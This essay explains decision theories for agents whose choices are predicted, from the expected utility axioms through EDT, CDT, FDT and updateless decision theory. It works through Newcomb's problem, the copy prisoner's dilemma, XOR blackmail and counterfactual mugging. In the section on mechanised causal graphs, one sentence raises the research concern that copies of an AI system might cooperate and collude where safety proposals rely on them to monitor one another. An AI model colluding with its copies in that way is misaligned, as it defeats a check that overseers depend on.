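# Decision theories for agents whose own choices are predicted, and the expected utility axioms they strain

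## What does expected utility theory assume, and why does a predictor cause trouble?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, or anything else that can deliberate and act) should choose when it is uncertain what will follow. Under expected utility theory, the standard doctrine, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theory's best-known axioms in 1944, and Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to agents who have to supply the probabilities themselves. Both versions treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on, in that its actions affect the world but nothing in the world carries information about how it will decide.

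This is accurate enough for a program playing chess. It fits badly when an agent is self-referential, meaning that its situation contains a prediction, copy, simulation or other model of its own decision making. Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed several decision procedures for such agents, which differ mostly in which parts of the standard theory they keep.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

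A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, for instance a 1/4 chance of a holiday in Amsterdam and a 3/4 chance of one in Cardiff. The prizes may themselves be lotteries, and the theory treats a compound lottery as equivalent to the simple one with the same final chances. Write pA + (1−p)B for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B when it is indifferent between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are these:

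- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preferences do not run in circles.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p, pA + (1−p)C ~ B. No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be offset.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing the same thing into both options does not change which is better.

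Independence is the most disputed of the four, and a case from the economist Maurice Allais illustrates why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a version with 100 numbered tickets, one of which determines the prize. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. If the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is changed to nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble, since they no longer have a sure thing to lose. But the two options still have the same prize on those tickets, so by independence the change should make no difference. The two preferences conflict because the first requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), where u is the value the person sets on each sum, and the second requires the reverse.

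The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences over all the lotteries that can be built from a finite set of outcomes. Such preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, the utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that

A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B), where EU(L) = Σ p(o)·u(o),

with the sum running over the outcomes o of lottery L and p(o) standing for the chance of each. Suppose someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok has to be 3/4. Put them at 1 and 5 instead, and Bangkok has to be 4. Either scale will do, because the preferences settle u only up to the choice of a zero and a unit.

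The theorem does not show that a rational agent must obey the axioms. That needs a separate argument, such as the money pumps (series of trades that leave an agent paying for something it could have kept for free) that Gustafsson collects in *Money-Pump Arguments*. The theorem also doesn't determine what anyone ought to want, or allow comparisons between one person's utilities and another's. An agent that obeys the axioms has preferences that look as if it calculated expected utilities, but it need not calculate anything. The most important limitation for self-referential agents is that the theorem covers lotteries whose probabilities are given, and few options outside a casino come with stated probabilities.

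### States, priors and policies

Savage's theory fills part of this gap. It starts from states of the world, which are whatever the agent is uncertain about and cannot control, and defines an act as a function from states to outcomes. Going for a walk without an umbrella is the act that yields a pleasant stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. From an agent's preferences among acts, given Savage's own axioms, one can recover both a utility function and a single probability function P over states, and the value of an act f is

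U(f) = Σ P(s)·u(f(s)).

The agent's prior P is the probability function it holds before it makes any observation. The standard response to an observation x is to update, which means replacing P(s) with the conditional probability P(s | x) = P(s and x)/P(x). This gives probability zero to every state that x rules out. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. An example is "Take the umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it." With two possible forecasts and two actions, there are four policies.

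When neither the states nor the agent's observations depend on its policy, it makes no difference whether the agent chooses a policy in advance or an action after observing. The prior value of a policy is a sum with one term for each observation, and each term depends only on the action the policy assigns to that observation. Choosing the best action for each observation after updating therefore maximises the whole sum.

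Savage's formula also needs states that are independent of the acts. Schwarz makes this a condition on any adequate decision matrix in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of reasoning that violates it. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. His mistake is to treat passing as a state when studying makes passing more likely. The sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart to the independence axiom, permits the agent to ignore states in which two acts have the same outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, this too is reasonable only if the choice of act does not alter how probable those states are.

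The student's problem is easy to fix by describing the states differently or letting the probabilities vary with the act. In Newcomb's problem, people disagree about what the fix should be.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. This version comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if the prediction was that the agent would one-box. The predictor has now left. The agent knows all this, and for simplicity her utility equals the money she receives.

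| | Opaque box full (one-boxing predicted) | Opaque box empty (two-boxing predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its being done. If the agent one-boxes, that is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it and filled the box. Reading 99% as the chance of a correct prediction whichever act she chooses, she computes

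one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

and takes one box. She does not need anything like 99%. With these payoffs one-boxing comes out ahead whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin would do.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. If q is her probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both. Two-boxing dominates, meaning that it pays more whether the box is full or empty, and for that reason *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) treats the causal argument as complete without any figure for q.

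The two rules differ in a single term. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write s for a hidden state, a for the act, e for what the agent ends up with and u(e) for its utility. In Newcomb's problem the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full. It may be correlated with the act, and together with the act it determines the result, so the joint probability breaks up as P(s, a, e) = P(s)·P(a | s)·P(e | s, a). The agent picks the act a that maximises

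EDT: Σ P(e | a)·u(e), where P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a)·P(s | a)
CDT: Σ P(e | do(a))·u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a)·P(s)

with the first sum in each line over e and the second over s. The expression do(a) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and stands for an intervention. Instead of learning that a has happened, one imagines reaching into the situation and setting the act to a. Mathematically this means deleting the factor P(a | s), which describes how the act normally goes along with the hidden state, and leaving everything else alone. The act then carries no news about the box, so a CDT agent uses P(s) where an EDT agent uses P(s | a).

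CDT has other formulations. Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of the conditional "if I were to do a, then s would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms avoided such conditionals by building the causal facts into the states. All of these versions imply two-boxing here.

The usual case for one-boxing is that one-boxers get rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, since a one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the opaque box contains. Some of them concede that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, but still hold that one-boxing after it is a mistake. This is consistent, but it means they recommend a disposition and condemn the act it produces. Everitt and colleagues describe a problem case for EDT, in which a parasite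 makes people both fond of cats and ill, so that petting a kitten is evidence of infection. An EDT agent avoids petting the kitten, even though petting it doesn't cause infection. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows her own desires already has this evidence before she acts, so EDT and CDT agree after all. Critics replied that not every agent knows herself that well. Professional philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing; in 2020 the shares were 39.0% and 31.2%.

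Everitt and colleagues argue that problems with this structure are common, even if nobody ever meets such a predictor. They arise whenever an act provides evidence about a state it does not cause. Their examples include employers judging whether an employee is trustworthy and parents guessing what their children intend. They add that an AI system may face better predictors than these, since a predictor could read the system's source code.

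### Which assumption fails

The EDT and CDT agents can have identical preferences over lotteries, and those preferences can satisfy all four axioms. Suppose both are offered a printed ticket with a 99% chance of $1,000,000, or another with a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000. Both prefer the first. They disagree about whether taking one box amounts to holding that ticket. The EDT agent believes it does, while the CDT agent treats one-boxing as a ticket with chance q of $1,000,000 and two-boxing as the same ticket with $1,000 added.

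The axioms constrain how an agent ranks lotteries, but they leave open which lottery belongs to which act. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that Savage's formula needs a probability distribution over results for each act, which Newcomb's problem does not specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* says that any expected utility theorist has to answer what it means to assign a probability on the supposition that the agent chooses a given act.

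Savage's demand for independent states does not resolve the problem either. If the states are "full" and "empty", his formula favours two-boxing by $1,000. But the states could also be "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", which have probabilities of 99% and 1% whichever act the agent chooses. The same formula then gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. "Full" and "empty" are causally independent of the act but not probabilistically independent, because the act is evidence about what the box contains. "Right" and "wrong" are probabilistically independent of the act but not causally independent, because once the contents are in place, the act determines whether the prediction is right. In ordinary problems the two kinds of independence coincide, so there is no need to specify which one the theory requires.

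The predictor also makes the odds depend on how the agent chooses. A CDT agent who expects to take both boxes will put q, the probability that the opaque box is full, at about 1%. She will value two-boxing at $11,000 and one-boxing at $10,000, and take both. If she were confident that she would one-box, she would put q near 99%, and the causal formula would value two-boxing at $991,000. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty if she foresees that the agent will choose at random. If she always foresees this, an agent who lets a fair coin decide between one box and two averages $500, whereas an even mixture of the two lotteries in the EDT calculation is worth $500,500. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem allows any two lotteries to be mixed, but here the agent can't produce that mixture by choosing between the two acts at random.

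Once a predictor is involved, three questions that the standard theory lets us answer together need separate answers. One is what a choice influences. EDT and CDT answer it differently, and Yudkowsky and Soares give a third answer in functional decision theory (FDT), where the agent treats its choice as determining the output of its decision function wherever that function is run, including in the predictor's model.

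A predictor also raises the question of when to update. The usual Newcomb problem hides this question because the agent observes nothing relevant between learning the rules and choosing. It becomes visible when both boxes are transparent. An agent who sees the million and updates on it is certain that the box is full, so EDT and CDT agree on taking both boxes. But an agent with that policy will rarely see a full box, so the policy is a poor one when judged by the prior. Updateless decision theory starts from this observation.

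A decision theory must also say how to combine value across possibilities. Expected utility theory adds up probability-weighted utilities, and preferences can be represented this way only if they satisfy some version of the independence axiom. An agent could instead take a geometric mean of several expected utilities, or judge each option by its worst case over a set of probability distributions. It would still have to decide whether its choice bears on what is in the box.

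## What should an agent take its choice to influence?

An EDT agent considers every correlation between her act and the rest of the world, while a CDT agent considers only the act's physical effects. Functional decision theory relies on a relation broader than physical causation but narrower than correlation. This relation must include a prediction of the agent's choice but exclude the parasite in the kitten case.

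### The decision function as a node

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate subjunctive dependence with calculators. Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe are adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, because both displays depend on the same sum. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her note also depends on the sum. A coincidental similarity, such as calculators in Paris and Tokyo both being pink, does not count, because buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

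An FDT agent thinks of herself as one of the calculators. Her decision function is a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. A good predictor has an accurate model of this function, so the prediction and the act both depend on the function's output. It doesn't matter that the prediction came first, just as it doesn't matter which calculator finished first.

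1. She starts with her probabilities P and a graph G of what depends on what. G is like a causal graph, but it also has nodes for the outputs of functions. One of these, labelled FDT(P, G, x), stands for the output of her own decision function when its inputs are P, G and her observations x.
2. She supposes that this node has the value a, where a is one of her available actions. As in Pearl's interventions, she sets the value by hand.
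3. She follows the arrows and recalculates everything downstream. Her body does a, her copies do a, and accurate predictors have predicted a. Everything else stays as it was.
4. She computes the expected utility of the result, repeats the exercise for her other actions, and does whichever came out best.

With V for utility and E for expected value, the rule differs from CDT like this:

FDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]
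CDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

The node FDT(P, G, x) refers to the calculation that uses it. This self-reference is harmless because the agent needs only a label for the output and doesn't have to know its value in advance. A theorem by Stephen Kleene shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

A CDT agent intervenes on her physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output of the decision function that produces the act. The CDT agent also conditions on what she sees, whereas a new observation changes which node the FDT agent intervenes on. This second difference matters only when what the agent sees depends on how she would respond to it, as in Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent.

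In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, so an FDT agent calculates the same expected utilities as an EDT agent and takes only the opaque box. She may be almost certain that it is full, since she knows that FDT agents take one box. This gives her no reason to take the other box too, because when she supposes a different output, she also supposes a different prediction.

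An FDT agent's choice depends on how the predictor works. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, imagine a world in which 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because her eye colour does not depend on her decision function.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

An agent and her exact copy are in separate rooms, and each must choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. Each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does, and each cares only about her own winnings. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the contents of the opaque box. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two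 problems have the same structure.

The CDT agent can't affect her copy's choice. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does, so she defects. Her copy reasons the same way, and they leave with $1,000 each. The EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation is excellent evidence that the copy cooperates too. In the FDT agent's graph, a single node for the decision function they share has an arrow to each prisoner. If she sets it to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000; if she sets it to "defect", she gets $1,000. She never considers the outcome in which she defects and the copy cooperates, because one function can't return two answers to the same input.

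The causal argument here rests on dominance, and Levinstein and Soares devised Death on Olympus as a case against dominance. Death predicts people's movements perfectly and has already fixed where he will come for you tomorrow. In Damascus or Aleppo you get 0 if he is there and 1,000 if he isn't. You can also pay to climb Mount Olympus, where those who die get to talk with the gods. Climbing is worth 500 on balance if Death is there and −1 if he isn't. Wherever Death is, either city gives you more than the mountain, so a CDT agent goes to one of the cities, meets Death and gets 0. EDT and FDT agents climb and get 500.

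Causal decision theorists need not accept this as a refutation. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, writes that he knows of no case where CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that dominance can't settle the matter, because which act dominates depends on what one holds fixed when comparing the acts. If one holds fixed that Death predicts correctly, the mountain is the best of the three.

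### XOR blackmail

The copy dilemma separates FDT from CDT, and Levinstein and Soares use a problem about a letter to separate FDT from EDT. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. In the letter, the predictor states that it has sent the letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true (the logical operation XOR): there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. The letter arrives, and she must decide whether to pay.

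The EDT agent pays, because she takes the letter as given and conditions on each act. If she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000.

The CDT agent reasons that paying won't remove any termites. Let p be her probability that the house has them. Then

paying: −$1,001,000 × p − $1,000 × (1 − p)
refusing: −$1,000,000 × p

and paying costs $1,000 more whatever p is. She refuses.

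Levinstein and Soares give the same two sums for the FDT agent, reasoning that the output of her decision function has no influence on termites. Strictly, the first sum counts the $1,000 payment too often. If she is someone who pays, the letter comes only when the house has no termites, so the payment should appear only in the second term. If the chance of termites is 10%, a policy of paying loses $100,900 on average and a policy of refusing loses $100,000. This correction reduces the gap to $900, but she still refuses.

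CDT and FDT agents refuse to pay for different reasons. A CDT agent with termites believes that if he had paid, he would still have received the letter and would have lost $1,001,000. That would make the predictor wrong, which the problem rules out. An FDT agent with termites believes that if he had paid, the letter would not have come.

This is a better test of EDT than the kitten case, because Eells's appeal to self-knowledge doesn't help EDT here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent pays even if she knows in advance that she will. Before the letter arrives, how she would respond to it is no evidence about termites. The letter creates the correlation, because the predictor sends it only for certain combinations of termites and response. An agent who conditions on the letter and then on her act therefore treats paying as evidence that she has no termites, and a predictor who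 knows this can collect $1,000 from her whenever she has none.

### The theories in one notation

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the three theories in one kind of diagram. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the decision D, the prediction P and the utility U, with arrows from D and P to U. It doesn't show why D and P tend to agree. A mechanised causal graph adds a mechanism node for each variable, which sets the probability of each value of the variable given the variable's other causes. The decision's mechanism, R, is the agent's decision rule, and the prediction's mechanism is M. Arrows run from R to D and from M to P. Another arrow runs from R to M, because a good predictor's way of predicting depends on the agent's rule.

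Each theory then corresponds to an operation on the graph:

EDT: maximise E[U | D = d, Obs]
CDT: maximise E[U | do(D = d), Obs]
FDT: maximise E[U | do(R = r)]

When the EDT agent conditions on D, information flows back up to R, across to M and down through P to U. The CDT agent's intervention on D cuts the arrow from R, which blocks this route. The FDT agent intervenes on R instead, so the effect reaches U through both the decision and the prediction. She also doesn't condition on Obs, the agent's observations. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if it evaluates decision rules without conditioning on observations, and updateful if it evaluates acts and does condition on them.

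A theory must also specify what it means to intervene on a rule. Suppose the agent and her copy run the same source code. Changing R could mean changing the result of compiling that code on the agent's machine, which doesn't affect the copy. Or it could mean changing how the code compiles wherever it exists, which changes the copy too. MacDermott and colleagues call the first notion of causation, which CDT uses, physical and the second, which FDT uses, logical. Combining these distinctions gives six theories.

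| | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Copy dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Under updateless CDT, an agent evaluates rules by their ordinary physical effects. She takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem because her rule causes the prediction. Some causal decision theorists were already willing to cultivate the disposition to take one box. Among these problems, only the copy dilemma requires logical causation.

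Nobody knows how to measure the logical causation that FDT relies on, either. One can learn the correlations EDT needs by watching similar agents and recording how they fare. For CDT, one could run a randomised trial that assigns acts to agents, provided the predictor can't foresee the assignments, and for updateless CDT, a trial that assigns rules. No one can describe an experiment that would reveal logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem and suggest updateless EDT as an adequate substitute, since it needs only correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in cases like the kitten, which many philosophers regard as poorly defined. They have a practical interest in the copy dilemma because people can duplicate an AI system's code, and copies that cooperate might collude where safety proposals rely on them to police one another.

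### Supposing the impossible

A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If an agent's decision function returns "one box", it does so necessarily, and supposing that it returns "both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Claims about what would follow from such a supposition are called logical counterfactuals, and there is no accepted account of which ones are true. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this. Their formula for functional decision theory (FDT) takes the graph G as given, and they describe how to discover that graph as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though its falsity may well be impossible, and an FDT agent needs answers only to narrow questions, such as how a predictor's guess would change.

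Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. In a proof by contradiction, a mathematician supposes something false and accepts whatever follows, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if FDT returned "both", the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Schwarz also worries that an agent who makes the supposition may violate the probability calculus. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which may entail that the supposition is false. But the theorem of James Joyce's that Yudkowsky and Soares use to place FDT within expected utility theory assumes coherent probabilities.

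Schwarz suggests that the agent instead suppose something possible, such as that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares had already considered a similar variant, in which the agent imagines having a different decision function. They object that the predictor modelled the function she actually has. For the prediction to change, she must imagine that everyone who models the old function gets the new one's answers, which again requires the impossible supposition.

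That reply is weaker for predictors than for copies. If the agent had been a different kind of person, a predictor who examined her would have noticed and filled the box accordingly. This is ordinary causal influence, and updateless CDT relies on it. But her being a different kind of person would not have affected a copy in another room.

Yudkowsky and Soares accuse CDT of the same fault. They say a CDT agent imagines her act changing while the output of her decision function stays the same, which is like imagining a working calculator that displays the wrong sum. Schwarz denies this. He says that when causal decision theorists consider taking one box, they imagine that the agent's decision function returns "one box" and the predictor has made a mistake, which is possible if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

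*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper, includes a commentator's more modest reading of FDT. The commentator suggests that people's decision theories are fine, but that people lack a correct way to formalise problems with very good predictors. FDT would supply one, and standard methods could then find the answer. This would make FDT less of a rival to CDT, but someone would still have to specify which arrows belong in the graph.

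### Which systems run the same function?

An FDT agent also needs to know which parts of the world compute her decision function. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no fact of the matter about this. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours would show none, and none where ours would show one. The calculator does ordinary addition if the sign is the local way of marking positive numbers, but it computes a different function if the sign means what it means here. The device is physically the same in both cases, so its physics alone doesn't determine which function it computes.

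Most predictors are not exact copies of the agent. A sibling, or a psychologist with a rough model of the agent, runs something that only resembles her decision function. Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms and leave it to future work. Correlation is not an adequate measure. Suppose a gene inclines people to take both boxes, and the predictor tests for the gene. The output of the agent's function is then evidence about her genes, and if she treats that evidence as influence, she is using a form of EDT. MacAskill also objects that FDT makes rational choice depend on arbitrarily small changes in the world, because there must be some point between a predictor who reads a crude outward sign and one who models the agent's reasoning at which she should switch from two boxes to one.

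A 2026 variant, pragmatic FDT, tries to do without logical counterfactuals or a general definition of sameness. The agent first works out what a CDT agent would do and keeps that as her default. She then looks for processes that match her own decision making once she relabels their inputs and outputs. The foreign calculator matches ours once the signs are swapped, so she doesn't need to decide what the sign really means. She finds matches with ordinary tests: comparing code, feeding two systems many inputs in search of one where they diverge, or checking a predictor's record with randomised trials. She estimates the probability that each match is genuine, assuming that a genuine match will do as she does and a false one will behave as the default analysis predicts. She departs from the default only if that raises her expected utility.

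In the copy dilemma, suppose the agent expects by default that the copy will defect. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 times the probability of a match, and defecting is worth $1,000, so she cooperates if the probability of a match is above 0.1%. She finds no match with the predictor who tests for a gene, so she takes both boxes. Pragmatic FDT also allows MacAskill's sharp switches, because a usable match has to appear at some point as predictors improve.

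Pragmatic FDT gives up some generality. Two agents who differ in their skill at finding matches will choose differently, and a predictor who rewards people for picking their second-best option will defeat the procedure. A deeper difficulty is that the tests can show that two processes give the same output, but pragmatic FDT simply assumes that this is a reason for an agent to act as though she controlled both. A CDT agent may accept every test result and still reject that assumption.

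Schwarz's Procreation case is about how far such control could reach. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT returned "no children", he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So he has children. A reader of Schwarz's post objected that if each father is certain to choose as his son does, the chain of fathers has no possible beginning. Schwarz replied that he had only a probable connection in mind. The case also depends on how FDT treats observations, because the man already knows he was born. So does the Bomb case, in which, as *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes it, an FDT agent knowingly chooses to burn to death.

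### How much can a causal agent recover?

Schwarz would get agents to cooperate by changing what they want. If each prisoner in the copy dilemma cares about the other's winnings as much as her own, she compares their combined winnings. When the copy cooperates, the total is $2,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,001,000 if she defects. When the copy defects, it is $1,001,000 if she cooperates and $2,000 if she defects. Cooperation therefore dominates, so a CDT agent chooses it. Concern for others doesn't lead her to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

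The statistician Radford Neal argues in *When to take one box, when to take two* that a predictor could beat the 50.05% threshold with present-day methods, by sorting people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and consulting records of what people in each category chose before. The difficulty is stopping participants from working out the prediction themselves. Neal discusses a fictional game show in which an oracle asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. In a genuine Newcomb problem, nothing a participant knows should change her probability that the prediction is correct, given her choice. A new student who hasn't heard her classmates' opinions, and who considers herself typical of them, might satisfy this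 condition.

Neal takes both boxes when the predictor has used statistics about other people, because the participant's choice can't alter those statistics. He hopes that anyone who sees how the predictor works will agree. An FDT agent would probably also take both boxes, for the same reason that she ignores a predictor who looks at eye colour. MacAskill counts it as a fault of FDT that it doesn't recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, but it isn't a fault if Neal is right about these versions.

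But nearly perfect prediction, Neal argues, would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail. Functionalism holds that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If that is right, the simulation would be conscious too, and its experience would be indistinguishable from the participant's. Someone deliberating in front of the boxes therefore can't tell whether she is the participant or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice physically causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

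CDT now favours taking one box. One-boxing adds $1,000,000 to the original's winnings if she is the simulation, and two-boxing adds $1,000 if she is the original, so one-boxing is better whenever her probability of being the simulation is above about 0.1%. This assumes that, as a simulation, she would care about what the original receives. Neal finds that she may do best to choose at random if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations.

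Neal's two verdicts cover much of what made FDT attractive in Newcomb's problem and require no logical counterfactuals, but they don't extend to the copy dilemma. Neal holds that defecting is correct in the prisoner's dilemma on the usual assumptions about what the prisoners want, and uncertainty about which copy one is wouldn't change this. Whichever room the agent is in, her choice doesn't affect the choice made in the other, and defecting adds $1,000 to her own winnings. Two CDT agents who care only about their own winnings will therefore each leave with $1,000, although each would have received $1 million if both had cooperated.

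## Should an agent choose single actions or a whole policy?

EDT and CDT agents disagree about Newcomb's problem, but they agree about a problem that Vladimir Nesov posted in March 2009 under the title *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being who predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses smaller sums than Nesov did, and I use them here. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether she would have paid on heads, and gives her $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all this when the coin lands heads and Omega asks her for the $10.

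Before the toss, the two policies had these values:

paying: ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45
refusing: $0

After the toss, an agent who updates on the result gives tails a probability of zero. Paying now loses $10 and refusing loses nothing, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. Nesov stipulates that paying has no further effects, so the agent can't hope for a later reward. The conflict doesn't require a perfect predictor, because with these sums paying is the better policy before the toss whenever Omega's predictions are more than 55% accurate.

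Updating is harmless in ordinary problems because each term in a policy's prior value depends only on the action the policy prescribes for one observation. In counterfactual mugging, the tails term depends on what the policy prescribes on heads. An agent that updates after seeing heads leaves that term out.

An agent is dynamically consistent if she carries out her earlier plan when the time comes. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* defines this more exactly. A plan is choosable if an agent who was sure of following it could rationally settle on it in advance, and implementable if she could rationally follow it at every choice. Dynamic consistency requires the choosable plans to be exactly the implementable ones. For an EDT agent, paying Omega is choosable but not implementable.

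Whether a CDT agent plans to pay depends on when she makes the plan. She would commit to paying before Omega examines her, because the commitment would affect the prediction. After the examination, a commitment can no longer affect the prediction, so she would refuse even before learning how the coin fell. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes the same point about a predictor who reads the agent's DNA at birth, in which case a CDT agent would have to commit herself before she was born.

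In a symmetric variant, a policy of refusing leaves the agent poorer in the actual world, not just in one that never came about. Omega asks for $10 however the coin lands, and pays $100 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up with $90 for certain, and someone who always refuses ends up with nothing. An updateful agent still refuses, because however the coin lands, the $100 depends on what she would have done had it landed the other way. A causal decision theorist can defend refusing with the same argument she uses for two-boxing, that whatever Omega has predicted, keeping the $10 leaves her $10 richer.

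This conflict can arise even when nobody announces a prediction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contains an equivalent game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it. Suppose she loses p² dollars, where p is the probability that the other player, who knows how she reasons, assigns to her card being high. When she holds a low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she shows every low card, the other player will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, the other player can't tell which kind she holds, and she loses only 25 cents each time.

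### Two updateless rules

Wei Dai published the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009. It describes an AI's decision algorithm that has access to its own source code S and to a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The world is a program that runs S, and the algorithm may be unsure which of several programs it is. For each output it could return in response to X, the algorithm estimates how those programs would run, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai doesn't specify the "mathematical intuition" that makes these estimates, so he doesn't solve the problem of logical counterfactuals.

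The algorithm never updates explicitly. When it receives X, it can ignore any program whose course doesn't depend on the algorithm's response to X, but it doesn't need to set that program's probability to zero. In counterfactual mugging, the tails program never gives S the input "heads", but it contains Omega's prediction of what S would return for that input. The algorithm therefore has to include the tails program in its sums, so it pays Omega.

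An updateless agent still uses its observations. In another of Dai's examples, the algorithm earns a score for forecasting each draw from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. It does best by reporting the proportion of red among the remaining balls, as an updating agent would. MacAskill overlooks this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* when he imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and preferred hummus. He thinks that an agent who chooses by her prior would have to take the avocado. Abram Demski replied in a comment that the best policy according to the prior is to eat whichever sandwich turns out to taste better.

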